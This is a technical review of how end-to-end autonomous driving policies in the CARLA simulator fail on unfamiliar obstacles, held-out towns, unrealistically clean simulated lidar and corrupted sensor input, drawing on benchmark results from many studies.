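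The categories also differ in what the familiar route contains. In the steering category, the unfamiliar route replaces or rearranges one obstacle, which makes it the fairest test of whether a familiar object or layout triggers the manoeuvre. The four policies' HM was only 56 to 68 even with the standard obstacles. For a closed road, or pedestrians walking in the lane, the familiar route has no obstacle, and a policy scores close to 100 by following an open road. The average fall of 53.6% therefore combines the effect of unfamiliar objects with the effect of a harder task.

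### A closed road and a printed wall

A crash alone does not show whether a policy failed to detect the obstacle or detected it and drove on. To help distinguish the two, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD draw boxes around the objects they detect and SimLingo can describe the scene in words, while PlanT 2.0 needs no detector.

In one class, trucks, vans or hay bales close the entire road. The car should stop, and after 60 seconds the simulator removes the obstacle. PlanT 2.0's HM fell by 69.5%, the most of any policy, and TransFuser++'s by 26.7%, the least. In the example shown, TransFuser++ drew a box around the vehicle in its path but still planned to drive at full speed, so the failure was in planning.

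Under Fail2Drive's 60-second rule, a car that waits can still finish the route, so stopping correctly does not lower its score. In a test by Bulat and colleagues, by contrast, two parked cars closed a lane and stayed there. SimLingo drove into them every time and averaged a driving score of 52.2, while the three drivers that always stopped averaged 38 to 41.

A harder version puts a wall across the road. Four of the five walls carry a photograph of a road, and the fifth has a brick texture. The HM of all four policies fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo's response to one photograph suggests a perception failure, because it bent its planned path to follow the printed road and correctly identified a car in the picture. In another scene, it reacted to the wall but failed at planning, trying to get past by changing lanes even though the wall blocked both lanes.

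The photographs do not explain the whole result. An HM of 0 means no policy passed the brick wall either. TransFuser++ also had lidar, which measures the distance to a flat picture as easily as to a plain wall. If the wall was on PlanT 2.0's object list, no picture could have misled that planner. None of the policies had experience of stopping for a static object and waiting, which could have caused these crashes even with perfect perception.

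SimLingo did almost as badly behind a group of pedestrians walking in its lane. Its HM fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of cases. It often slowed down but described a nonexistent car or cyclist. A wrong description suggests a perception error, though a policy that brakes after misidentifying an obstacle has at least detected something ahead.

### Obstacles that the sensors registered

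Steering scores were lowest on routes with objects that standard CARLA never uses as obstacles. HM on these routes was 11.4 for HiP-AD, 11.7 for PlanT 2.0, 11.9 for SimLingo and 22.8 for TransFuser++. Many of the objects come from the same source as CARLA's original ones, so unusual textures or drawing styles probably explain little of the low scores.

In the TransFuser++ example, the obstacle is clearly visible in the camera image and the lidar points, but the detector drew no box around it. TransFuser++ learns to draw boxes as an additional task, for the kinds of object in its training data. Its planner uses shared features instead of the finished boxes, so information about the obstacle could still have reached it.

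For comparison, PlanT 2.0 has no detector that could miss an obstacle, and it still scored 11.7, which points to planning as the problem. But its training data listed static objects only at construction sites, so a table or a trampoline appears in its input as an ordinary static object with an unfamiliar size and position. The model therefore has very little experience of what its input can contain, even if that input is exact.

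Standard cars parked at unusual angles produced the opposite combination. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often drew the bounding box at CARLA's usual angle, whatever the car's real one. Both policies still steered past in some of these scenes, so the planner evidently did not need the exact angle there. The error would matter more where a car's rear sticks out further than the predicted box.

### Does one collapse show a lidar shortcut?

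The construction site is the clearest case of a trigger because the researchers removed parts of a familiar scene and added nothing new. Without the cones, PlanT 2.0's HM fell from 100 to 0. The large warning sign was still in its lane and on its object list, so planning must have failed. The result also confirms in closed-loop driving what the planner's open-loop tests had suggested.

TransFuser++ depended on the sign at CARLA's construction sites. When the researchers removed the sign and left the rest of the site, the model's HM fell from 33.2 to 0. The HM of SimLingo, which has a camera but no lidar, fell only from 75.7 to 56.1. *Fail2Drive* concludes that TransFuser++ had overfitted to the pattern of lidar points that these sites produce.

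This explanation is possible, but the comparison supports it only weakly. The two policies also differ in their image networks, their pretraining and how they produce a plan. SimLingo builds on a large vision-language model trained on many pictures of roadworks, which could explain its smaller loss. TransFuser++ was already failing most of these routes before the sign was removed, so losing its last few successes was enough to bring its score to zero. Counts this small can also change between runs. When Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same traffic seed, they got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2.

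There is also some evidence against it. The version of TransFuser++ that Zimmerlin's group tested stayed in the oncoming lane after the cones had left the camera image, so it seems to have relied on the camera, at least for timing its return.

A direct test would edit one sensor at a time:

| | Sign in the lidar data | Sign removed from the lidar data |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign in the camera image** | normal scene | Does the lane change disappear? |
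| **Sign removed from the camera image** | Does the lane change disappear? | the published test |

The published test removed the sign from the camera and lidar data at once, so it shows that TransFuser++ depends on the sign but doesn't show which sensor it relies on to detect it. The lidar explanation would be right if TransFuser++ stopped changing lanes only when the sign was missing from the lidar data.

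### Changing one distance at a time

Removing an object tests whether a policy uses it as a cue. To test whether policies respond to free space, Bulat and colleagues changed a single distance and repeated the drive. The policies they tested included TransFuser v6, which leads the Fail2Drive results together with another policy, BridgeDrive.

In one test, two cars were parked on opposite sides of the road and the gap between them was narrowed from 3.64 m to nothing. TransFuser v6 stopped in all 12 runs where the gap was too narrow. It began trying to pass at a gap of about 2.82 m and passed without contact from about 2.84 m. A policy that reacted only to the presence of parked cars would have done the same at every width, so TransFuser v6 must have responded to the space between them. In the 12 runs where the gap was too narrow, TransFuser++ also stopped every time and HiP-AD stopped in 11,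 while BridgeDrive and SimLingo never stopped.

With other objects, the model's decisions no longer matched the available space. Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine and two waste bins beside an open road and moved them further into the lane step by step. TransFuser v6 did not pass in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing reached into the lane. It passed in every run only when the objects were furthest into the lane. The presence of the objects seems to have stopped it, whether or not there was room.

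The type of object made little difference in an easier test. Fourteen objects, among them a mailbox, a trampoline and a barbecue grill, each stuck out half a metre into the lane and left about 8 m of free road. Five learned policies passed cleanly in 204 of 210 runs. In the other six, TransFuser v6 did not attempt to pass on four occasions, at a vending machine and a plastic chair, and BridgeDrive started late twice at the vending machine. With so much room, a policy may need only a small correction or none, whereas Fail2Drive's obstacles require a detour.

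In these results, some driving policies judge a gap between parked cars quite well. This is evidence against the broadest reading of Fail2Drive, that driving policies have no concept of free and occupied space. But these policies lack a concept that works equally well for any object, so their success depends on which objects a test uses.

### A town left out of training

Layouts can act as cues too. A policy might learn where a particular street bends, or how a scenario usually looks at a given junction. Researchers test for this by leaving Town13 out of the training data and then evaluating the policy on that town's validation routes. Nguyen and colleagues report these results for two sensor-based policies, and Gerstenecker and colleagues report them for PlanT 2.0.

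| Policy | NDS, Town13 in training | NDS, Town13 left out | Route completed, in training | Route completed, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v5 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 69% | 50% |
| TransFuser v6 | 14.7 | 4.0 | 72% | 40% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 28.6 | 13.4 | 91% | 83% |

TransFuser v6 lost 72% of its normalized driving score, TransFuser v5 lost 57% and PlanT 2.0 lost 53%. Unfamiliar buildings and road surfaces cannot explain PlanT 2.0's loss because they are not in its input. If the same causes affect all three policies, a good part of the loss in the sensor-based TransFuser policies is also unrelated to appearance.

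The percentage losses are similar, but their causes differ. Without the town in training, TransFuser v6 drove about as safely as before, with an average penalty factor per kilometre of 0.22 compared with 0.20, but it got stuck or lost sooner and covered a much smaller part of each route. PlanT 2.0 still covered most of the distance, so nearly all of its loss came from additional infractions.

The reduced variety of the training data is a more serious problem for this comparison. Gerstenecker and colleagues repeated data from the other towns to keep PlanT 2.0's training set the same size, but the version without Town13 was still trained on fewer streets and fewer instances of each scenario. It might therefore have driven worse anywhere. The two sensor-based policies probably have the same problem to some degree.

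A control would remove an equally large share of data from the other towns and keep Town13. If PlanT 2.0 still scored near 28.6, the loss would come from not having trained on Town13. If its score fell to about 13, the reduced variety of training data would be enough to explain the loss. Fail2Drive avoids this difficulty by testing the same trained policy on both routes of a pair, so its results are much better evidence that policies depend on particular objects than the Town13 results are that they depend on particular streets.

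### Would more varied data cure it?

One can object that these failures reflect only gaps in the training data. The training data included no closed roads, so it is unsurprising that the policies did not stop at one. On this view, the remedy is to train on more objects and layouts, and the word "shortcut" adds little.

The objection is strongest for the wall and the closed road, which demand behavior that the teacher never demonstrated. It is weaker for the construction site without cones. PlanT 2.0 had encountered the warning sign at every construction site in its training data, always blocking a lane, yet it drove into the sign when the cones were absent. It had plenty of examples of the sign, but none in which the sign and the cones appeared separately.

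In that sense, the objection is compatible with calling the dependence a shortcut. A shortcut persists because the data contain no counterexample, so suitable counterexamples should weaken it. The braking results fit this. Policies in CARLA learn to brake for pedestrians, cars, lights and signs, but to steer around only a few kinds of obstacle, and their braking transferred to new causes far better than their steering did. The greater variety of reasons to brake plausibly explains this difference, although braking is also a simpler manoeuvre.

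There is some direct evidence that broader experience helps. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) let SimLingo drive CARLA's standard training routes and had a rule-based teacher take over around collisions and other mistakes. They then trained the policy further on about 51,000 frames from these moments, mixed with some of its original data. Its success rate rose from 55% to 66% on Fail2Drive's changed routes, but only from 79.3% to 80.0% on familiar routes. The policy also began to stop at closed roads, which the training routes do not contain.

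The additional training contained no new obstacles, so the policy apparently improved by practising near-collisions with familiar ones. This is encouraging, because nobody can model every object that might end up on a road. But Zhong and colleagues also replaced SimLingo's vision-language network. The Fail2Drive baseline matches the original version's published scores, so the new network may account for some of the gain, although the two versions did about equally well on Bench2Drive. Even with the new network and the additional training, the policy failed a third of the changed routes.

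Evidence on the effect of object variety comes from outside driving. *SimFoundry* (2026), which presents a system for generating simulated scenes to train robots, reports that robots trained with more varied objects coped better with unseen ones. If driving policies respond the same way, training on more types of obstacle should improve how they handle types left out of training. A policy that memorised each new type would improve only on the types in its training. Researchers could test this by building new scenarios with the Fail2Drive software, provided the test objects do not appear in training.

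## Simulated lidar and the returns it leaves out

TransFuser++ planned to drive into obstacles that its lidar had registered, so a policy may not respond to shape even when its sensor measures it directly. CARLA's lidar is also far more regular than a real one. Solid objects within range nearly always produce points, and empty space never does. A policy that learns these rules in simulation may rely on them in real driving, where they often fail.

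### How a real lidar measures distance

A lidar sends out a short pulse of infrared light and times the echo. If the echo arrives after t seconds, the distance is

d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A pulse takes 667 nanoseconds to reach a surface 100 m away and come back, and a timing error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 cm. The sensor also records the strength of the echo, called the intensity.

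The sensor registers an echo only if it stands out from sunlight and other background light. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, give the received power as

P_r = P_t · D² · η · σ / (4π · R⁴ · β²)

P_t is the transmitted power, D is the width of the receiver's opening, η accounts for losses in the air and the sensor, R is the distance, and β is the angular width of the beam. The target's effective size, σ, depends on its material and the angle at which the beam hits it. If a surface fills the beam, the lit area grows as R², so the received power falls as 1/R² instead of 1/R⁴.

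Manufacturers quote different maximum ranges for different surfaces. *Automotive Lidar Modelling Approach Based on Material Properties and Lidar Capabilities* describes checking these figures with test targets that reflect 10%, 50% and 95% of the light. If we ignore losses in the air, a sensor that can just detect a large 95% target at 200 m cannot detect a 10% target beyond about 65 m.

### How CARLA computes a return

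CARLA's rays are infinitely thin and give the exact distance to the first surface they meet. The sensor's source code, CARLA's *RayCastLidar.cpp*, then computes the intensity from that distance alone:

I = exp(−a · d)

Here a is the attenuation of the air. The formula has no term for the material or the angle, so a tire and a license plate at the same distance have the same intensity. CARLA documents these settings:

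| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 m | limits how far the rays reach |
| Atmospheric attenuation | 0.004 per metre | sets a in the formula |
| Range noise | 0 | adds a random error along the ray, with this standard deviation |
| General drop-off | 0.45 | removes this share of rays at random before tracing them |
| Intensity limit | 0.8 | points with a higher intensity never drop out because of it |
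| Drop-off at zero intensity | 0.4 | sets the chance of losing a point with no intensity |

Below the intensity limit, the chance of losing a point rises in a straight line as the intensity falls:

p = 0.4 · (1 − I / 0.8)

Suppose a user raises the range to 120 m and a ray points at a black car 100 m away. The intensity is exp(−0.4) = 0.67, so p is 6.5%. The general drop-off first removes 45% of rays, so the ray produces a point 0.55 × 0.935 = 51% of the time. That point lies at exactly 100 m unless the user has added noise. A white wall in the same place would give the same figures.

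The intensity only falls below the 0.8 threshold beyond 56 m, so at the default range of 10 m the intensity-based drop-off never removes a point. CARLA's intensity also falls too slowly with distance. Between 50 and 100 m it falls by 18%, while the real signal from a large surface falls by 75%.

CARLA's other lidar, which labels each point with the class of its object, has no noise setting. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025) describes adding random range errors to the sensor's output.

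### What real scans lose and add

*Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs* (Guillard, Vemprala et al., 2022) distinguishes random ray drop, caused by sensor noise, from physical ray drop, caused by surfaces such as glass. CARLA's general drop-off imitates only the random kind. It drops each ray independently with probability 0.45, so if ten rays point at an object, the chance of losing all of them is 0.45¹⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. A real sensor can lose all ten at once because they all hit the same dark or shiny surface. An absence of points is therefore stronger evidence in CARLA than in reality that nothing is there.

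A simulator that simply deleted dark objects would also be wrong, because dark and wet surfaces do not follow a simple rule. In the road tests of *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle’s LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*, a black sheet 10 m away produced no points in rain of 20 mm per hour or more. In rain of 10 mm per hour, it produced more points than in dry weather at distances up to 30 m, apparently because droplets made it more reflective. *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* compared a black car with a white one of the same model. The white car's echoes were about 10% stronger at distances up to 80 m, but the two cars produced almost the same number of points.

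Glass and mirrors also cause errors by sending the pulse away from the sensor or bouncing it off a second surface, which puts a point where nothing exists. A real pulse can also pass through a car window and hit the seats. In CARLA, moving vehicles have a simplified collision shape made of a single material, so the pulse stops at the windows. Every car then has a complete outer shell, and a policy could learn to recognise cars by it.

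A real beam also widens with distance, so a single pulse can hit both the edge of a truck and the road behind it, producing two echoes. *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans* describes a sensor that can keep the strongest echo, the last one or both. *A Review of LIDAR Radiometric Processing* explains that very reflective objects far away can look larger than they are because the edge of the widened beam still hits them. CARLA's thin rays stop at one surface, so the edges of vehicles and the gaps between them are unrealistically sharp.

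Motion distorts real scans because a rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to turn once. A car with a relative speed of 30 m/s moves 3 m in that time. If it fills a quarter of the view as it passes, the sensor scans it for 25 milliseconds, and the car appears up to 0.75 m too long or too short. CARLA freezes the world during each simulation step. If the simulator runs at 20 steps per second and the lidar turns ten times per second, each half of a scan captures a motionless scene. Within each half, the length and position of a moving vehicle are exact.

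Finally, real lidar can register rain, snow, dust and exhaust, which all scatter light back to the sensor. *Data Augmentation of Automotive LIDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Situations* shows spray from a wet road producing points in an L shape, much like the side and rear of a car, and warns that this could cause needless braking. Filtering out such points risks removing a real vehicle. In CARLA, a user can raise the attenuation to weaken distant returns, but this never creates a false one, so a policy trained there can safely treat every cluster of points as an object.

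These cues follow from how the two kinds of sensor work, but that does not show whether driving policies rely on them. Most of the measurements concern object detectors rather than driving policies.

### Detectors trained on simulated scans

A lidar detector draws boxes around the objects in a scan. Its average precision (AP) runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many objects it finds, how many false boxes it draws and how closely its boxes must match the true ones. The results below require a 70% overlap unless stated otherwise.

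*Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues, 2023) cites an early experiment in which detectors trained in CARLA scored up to 87 when tested there, but the best scored only 19 on KITTI, a collection of real street recordings.

Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *LiDARsim*, built a simulator from real scans, with reconstructed streets and more than 25,000 reconstructed objects. They trained the same detector on several sources and tested it on KITTI's harder cases, using boxes on a top-down map:

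| Training data | AP on KITTI |
|---|---|
| CARLA's own lidar | 11.5 |
| CARLA, with points sampled from its depth camera | 42.2 |
| LiDARsim | 73.7 |
| KITTI | 80.0 |

The depth camera captured the detailed 3D model of each vehicle, while the lidar hit the simplified collision shape. The gain from 11.5 to 42.2 required no better model of the laser, so most of it probably came from better vehicle shapes. LiDARsim had an additional advantage in this test because its vehicles came from KITTI's own labelled data.

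In *Synth It Like KITTI*, Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with a newer version of CARLA, varied traffic and randomly tilted sensors. They rebuilt the vehicles' collision shapes so that rays could pass through windows. The scores are for 3D boxes on cases of moderate difficulty.

| Training data | AP on KITTI |
|---|---|
| CARLA, rays stop at windows | 54.0 |
| CARLA, rays pass through windows | 62.8 |
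| Same scans, with CARLA's full-size boxes as labels | 37.3 |
| See-through windows and a closer copy of KITTI's laser layout | 64.3 |
| The same, with simulated intensity as an input | 55.5 |
| KITTI | 82.9 |

The largest difference comes from the size of the labeled boxes, not from the lidar. Human annotators tend to draw tighter boxes than CARLA does, so Marcus and colleagues shrank the simulator's boxes in every version but one. Shrinking them raised the score by 25.5 points on identical scans. When they scored the same detections as flat boxes in the camera image, the two versions were nearly equal, at 80.8 and 80.7. Both detectors were evidently finding the cars, but one was drawing the boxes too large. A policy that outputs a path instead of boxes would not lose points for this, so detector scores can exaggerate the gap that matters for driving.

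Simulated intensity is the best evidence here of a shortcut in lidar. Adding it slightly improved detection of the hardest simulated cars, from 87.0 to 87.8, but lowered the score on real scans by 8.8 points. The lidar points were in the same places with and without intensity, so the detector must have learned something from the intensity that held in CARLA but not on KITTI. This happened even though Marcus and colleagues calculated intensity with a more elaborate formula than CARLA's, using surface angles and brightness from the camera image.

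Neither study compares the same scenes in simulation and reality, so differences in streets and traffic also affect the results. Huch and colleagues removed most of this problem by recording autonomous race cars on a track in Las Vegas and replaying the same drives in a simulator built on the Unity game engine. They trained each detector five times on 4,000 real scans and five times on 4,000 simulated scans. On real scans, the better detector averaged 52.0 after training on real data and 38.2 after training on simulated data.

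A gap remains even when the traffic is the same. Adding random range errors of about 2 cm to the simulated scans raised the score from 38.2 to 41.6, about a quarter of the way to 52.0. Dropping 20% of the points at random did not raise it. The real labels also contained errors, with one box about 0.8 m out of place. A detector trained on real data could partly adapt to such errors, so some of the gap may come from labelling.

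### How much does ray drop matter?

LiDARsim's tests on real city scans suggest that ray drop has only a moderate effect. Training without ray drop gave 69.2 AP, and removing a random 10% of the points gave 69.4. Using a network to predict which rays would fail gave 71.6. Keeping only the rays that had returned in the real scan, which is the best any such network could do, gave 72.3. Replacing the reconstructed vehicles with 140 designer-made models had a larger effect, lowering the score from 71.6 to 65.9.

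The results of Miyawaki, Nakashima and colleagues (2026), in *DRUM*, look completely different. Their networks label each point of a scan as car, pedestrian or background. The score is the average overlap for cars and pedestrians on real scans, in percent:

| Ray drop in the simulated training scans | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 |
| Random, at the average real rate | 40.2 |
| Learned by DRUM | 46.7 |

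The format of the input probably explains most of the difference. This network takes a scan as an image with one pixel per laser direction, so a lost ray leaves an empty pixel. Training scans without ray drop contain hardly any of these empty pixels, but real scans are full of them. In a list of points, a lost ray has no entry at all. A second experiment by Miyawaki and colleagues supports this explanation. Adding learned ray drop raised the overlap for cars from 6% to 56% in a network that takes images, but only from 30% to 41% in one that takes points and from 56% to 73% in one that takes small cubes of space.

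Random ray drop is thus enough to prevent the worst failures of image-based networks. A realistic drop pattern adds a smaller gain of 6.5 points in DRUM and 2.2 points in LiDARsim.

Guillard and colleagues trained a network on real pairs of camera images and scans to predict where pulses fail. Its loss function pushes predictions toward the median, so it removes points only from surfaces where most pulses fail, such as car windows. In CARLA, the network takes the rendered camera image as input, so its output depends on how the simulator draws glass. DRUM instead learns what whole scans look like from unlabelled real recordings and uses this to alter simulated ones. It takes about 8 seconds per scan on a high-end graphics processor. Processing a ten-minute drive with ten scans per second would take more than 13 hours, so DRUM is better suited to training data made in advance than to closed-loop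 tests.

Other recent simulators reconstruct real drives. *URL-Sim* (2026) describes one that fits a 3D model to a recorded scene and then trains a separate network to predict which rays drop out. According to *NIDAR* (2026), many such methods need real intensity measurements or a new fit for every scene, which makes it harder to simulate places that nobody has scanned.

Chen and Kuo (2026) give a reason not to concentrate on ray drop alone in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*. They trained detectors for fixed roadside lidars on simulated copies of two real intersections. At one intersection, the simulated cars were too small and had about half as many points as real cars at the same distance. Correcting size and density raised the average AP for cars from 56 to 63, at a required overlap of 50%. Huch and colleagues had found the opposite density error, with an average of 251 points on simulated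 cars and 219 on real ones.

Chen and Kuo's work also shows that a high realism score can be misleading. They matched the density of real scans in each small block of space, which raised their realism score from 0.589 to 0.947, close to the 0.949 that two sets of real scans scored against each other. But only about 29% of the points in the matched scans came from the simulated scene, and the rest were at random positions within their blocks. The score measures where points are on average, so it is poor evidence that individual cars look real.

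### From detection to driving

*Towards Zero Domain Gap* examines how lidar errors affect driving software as it detects vehicles, predicts their movements and plans a path. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues reconstructed twenty 20-second highway drives and ran the same software on both the real scans and the simulated ones. They could then correct one kind of error at a time by copying the relevant points from the real scan.

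An agreement of 1 in the table would mean the software detected the same objects in both scans. The last column gives the average distance between the two planned positions five seconds ahead.

| Simulated scan | Detection agreement | Difference in plan |
|---|---|---|
| Basic simulation, with motion during the scan | 0.77 | 3.22 m |
| Other vehicles frozen during the scan | 0.49 | 4.62 m |
| Real ray drop added | 0.75 | 3.30 m |
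| Real multiple echoes added | 0.79 | 2.71 m |
| Distances corrected | 0.88 | 1.80 m |
| Distances corrected and real ray drop added | 0.93 | 0.92 m |

Freezing the other vehicles, as CARLA does within each step, had a worse effect than any other change in the table. Multiple echoes made up only about 5% of the points, but including them reduced the difference in plans by 16%. Real ray drop helped only when the distances were also correct, in which case it halved the remaining difference. The distance correction covers sensor noise, see-through windows and badly reconstructed vehicles together, so its large effect does not show that noise alone matters.

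Detector scores predicted differences between these plans poorly. Adding multiple echoes and other stray points together reduced the difference in plans to 2.50 m, even though it slightly widened the gap in AP between real and simulated scans. A detector can have the same average score on real and simulated scans while making different mistakes, and missing one car directly ahead affects planning more than missing several far away.

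This is the most direct evidence about driving software, but it goes in the opposite direction from CARLA research, because it tests how software from a real self-driving project responds to simulated scans. The test was also open-loop. LiDARsim's closed-loop test ran a planner through 110 versions of a scene in which a hidden car turns into the planner's lane. The planner succeeded about 90% of the time, but there were no matching real drives to compare with this result.

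There is even less evidence for policies trained in CARLA. Nguyen and colleagues adapted TransFuser v6 to benchmarks made from real recordings, but because some of these had no lidar data, they replaced the lidar input with a fixed code for each position. The results therefore do not show whether anything the policy had learned from simulated lidar would work with a real sensor.

### Does lidar protect against camera shortcuts?

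The argument for adding lidar is that it measures where surfaces are, whereas a shadow or a printed road can mislead a camera. This is convincing for changes in lighting, because lidar provides its own light and dusk does not alter the scan much. In the earlier darkness test, the one policy with lidar was also the only one reported to slow down.

It is less convincing for familiar objects. On Fail2Drive's changed routes, TransFuser++ lost about the same share of its successes as the five camera-only policies did on average. Lidar gave it no clear advantage there, although the policies differ in many other ways.

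One likely reason is that lidar makes free space easier to measure but also adds another misleading cue, such as the usual pattern of points from a row of traffic cones. Marcus and colleagues' detector used a cue from simulated intensity that made it perform worse on real scans.

Lidar raised TransFuser v6's scores in CARLA, but those tests used the same kind of clean scans as the training. A better test would train one policy with lidar and one without on the same recordings, several times each, and compare how much each policy's score drops when a familiar object is replaced. Repeating the test with solid windows, see-through windows and false returns from spray would show how much of lidar's benefit depends on CARLA's unusually clean scans. The results would still apply only to simulation, and *Fail2Drive* likewise does not present its own results as directly transferable to real cars.

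## Driving with noisy and damaged sensors

CARLA's sensors get dirty or break only when an experimenter makes them. Mud on a lens or a blocked lidar changes a policy's input, but the road stays the same, and usually the correct action does too. Researchers therefore damage the sensor data during a simulated drive and measure how well the policy still drives. Failing such a test shows that a policy is fragile, but it's much harder to tell whether the policy had learned a shortcut.

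### Noise, local damage and loss

Ordinary noise changes every reading a little. With Gaussian noise, the simplest kind, each pixel value x becomes x + ε, where ε is a new random number from a normal distribution. Local damage affects only one region, as when mud hides the same patch of every image or dirt blocks one sector of a lidar scan. When a whole sensor fails, the policy gets a black image or a scan without usable points.

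Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, traced camera failures to individual parts. A scratched lens or a dead pixel alters the image, while water in the camera body can leave no image. Ceccarelli and Secci could not rank the failures by risk because they had no reference data. The mix of faults in a test is therefore the experimenter's choice, not an estimate of what happens on roads.

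The fault injector in *AVFI* (2019) intercepts each camera image CARLA sends to the driving network, alters it according to a fault model and passes it on. The network's action moves the car, and the injector then alters the next image, taken from the new position. The tool can also delay, drop or reorder data and flip bits in the hardware. These faults don't change the simulator's own record, so the collision count stays exact.

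Mud stays on a lens from one frame to the next, so a realistic test has to keep the damage in place. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) gives this as its reason for testing Chen and colleagues' camera-based student, a driving policy, instead of an object detector that processes images one at a time.

### How a small error grows

Let e be the car's distance from the lane centre at one step and n the error that perception adds at that step. If the policy's steering leaves a fraction a of the old deviation, then

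e(next) = a · e + n

Suppose a is 0.95 and perception is typically off by 5 cm. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the car's position has a standard deviation of 5 / √(1 − 0.95²) = 16 cm. If the error is always 5 cm to the left, perhaps because mud hides one edge of the road, the car's offset approaches 5 / (1 − 0.95) = 100 cm. That would take the car over the lane line, since a typical car has only about 75 cm to spare.

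The fraction a also depends on the car's position. A policy trained on good driving has few examples of recovering from far off centre, so a may rise above 1 there. If a is 1.05, the deviation doubles every 14 steps, or every 1.4 seconds at ten decisions per second.

An open-loop test misses this growth because the next recorded image doesn't depend on the error. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) compared the two kinds of test on a real car driving along a 450 m street at 20 km/h. It tested two separate systems, a simple network that steers from camera images and a lidar-based system.

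The camera network's steering error on recorded images correlated only moderately with its failures on the road (rank correlation 0.56). None of the five worst settings on recorded images were among the five worst on the road.

The lidar results were even less predictable. With impulse noise, at least 94% of the detections on recorded data remained at every severity, yet the car failed at all three. Randomly thinning the points cut detections to 65%, but the car still finished. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked cars briefly vanished from the detections during the real drives, which an average detection rate doesn't capture.

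### Closed-loop results in CARLA

In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on an embedded computer connected to CARLA and dropped some of its camera frames. The software had separate modules for perception, planning and control, and the cameras delivered ten frames per second.

| Frames dropped | Following a vehicle | Sharp turn | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
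| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

Losing one frame per second on average hardly changed the success rate for following another vehicle, but it made almost half of the overtaking attempts fail. Overtaking is probably affected most because it depends on up-to-date positions for several vehicles.

In *MaskFuser*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to reconstruct masked input, then tested it on Longest6 with parts of the camera and lidar input masked. It scored 49 DS on intact input, and their reported gains over the best older policy imply scores of about 30, 13 and 7 with 25%, 50% and 75% of the input masked. The older policy scored about 24, 11 and 5, so training with masked input helped but did not prevent a large drop.

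Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) make the widest comparison in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*. They added Gaussian noise, at the highest of five severities, to the input of five policies on Dev10, a set of ten Bench2Drive routes. They also tested a method that adjusts a small part of each network as it drives.

| Policy | DS, clean | DS, noisy | DS, noisy with adaptation |
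|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 74.2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 45.3 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 59.3 |
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| TCP | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.0 |

The adaptation method changes only a few scaling parameters, about 0.1% of a network on average. It adjusts them to make the perception outputs more confident and to bring the previous plan closer to where the car actually went. The second goal is weaker in a closed-loop test than on recorded data because the policy's own plan produces the movement, so a car that steadily follows a bad plan off the road would also satisfy it.

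All five scores rose by 4 to 9 points with adaptation. But the evaluation used only ten routes, and where Fang and colleagues tried several configurations, they reported the one with the highest score. TCP even scored higher with noise and adaptation than on clean input, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

### Why detection scores are not enough

In *Safety2Drive*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) damaged the input to object detectors in CARLA. Averaged over six scenarios, simulated snow cut the camera detector's average precision for cars from 0.86 to 0.20, and Gaussian noise cut it to 0.30. The lidar detector's average precision fell from 0.63 to 0.49 with snow and to 0.45 with noise.

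The benchmark also includes driving scores for four policies, between 49 and 64, but those come from separate tests without the corruptions. It therefore shows that damage harms detection but doesn't measure how much it harms driving.

### Estimating reliability cell by cell

When mud covers part of a lens, the rest of the image is still useful. Many methods for combining sensors can reduce their reliance on a whole camera but not on one patch of its image. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents VG-SAF, a method for discounting only the damaged part.

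Their training software damages clean camera images in eight ways and lidar scans in five:

| Extent | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image or scan | low light, motion blur, ghost images, color shift | loss of points with distance, noise in the readings |
| Part of it | noisy patches, glare spots, mud | blocked sector, dust-like false points |
| Total loss | black, white or snow-like image | jamming with false returns |

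The software adds the damage itself, so it also produces a mask M without human labeling. M runs from 0 for an intact pixel to 1 for a destroyed one.

One network processes camera images and another processes lidar scans. At each point they estimate both the scene and a variance V, which represents how unreliable that estimate is. Training pushes the variance on damaged input towards

log V(damaged) = log V(clean) + α · M

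For the camera, α is 3, so the target variance for a destroyed pixel is e³ (about 20) times the clean variance. At half damage, it is about 4.5 times the clean variance.

The method then divides the camera image into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and the lidar map into squares of 4 by 4 m. Each cell takes the highest variance inside it, V̄, after the method has put the different variances on a common scale. A local gate multiplies the cell's features by

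gate = exp(−η · V̄)

where η is a learned positive number. If η is 0.5, a clean cell with V̄ = 1 keeps 61% of its strength, while a muddy cell with V̄ = 10 keeps 0.7%.

A second factor divides trust between the camera and the lidar based on each sensor's lower-quartile variance, the value that a quarter of the cells fall below. If mud covers a fifth of the image, the lower quartile hardly changes and the camera keeps its share. Darkness raises the variance across the whole image, so trust moves towards the lidar. Neither share can fall below 15%. Both factors scale the features before the planner receives them.

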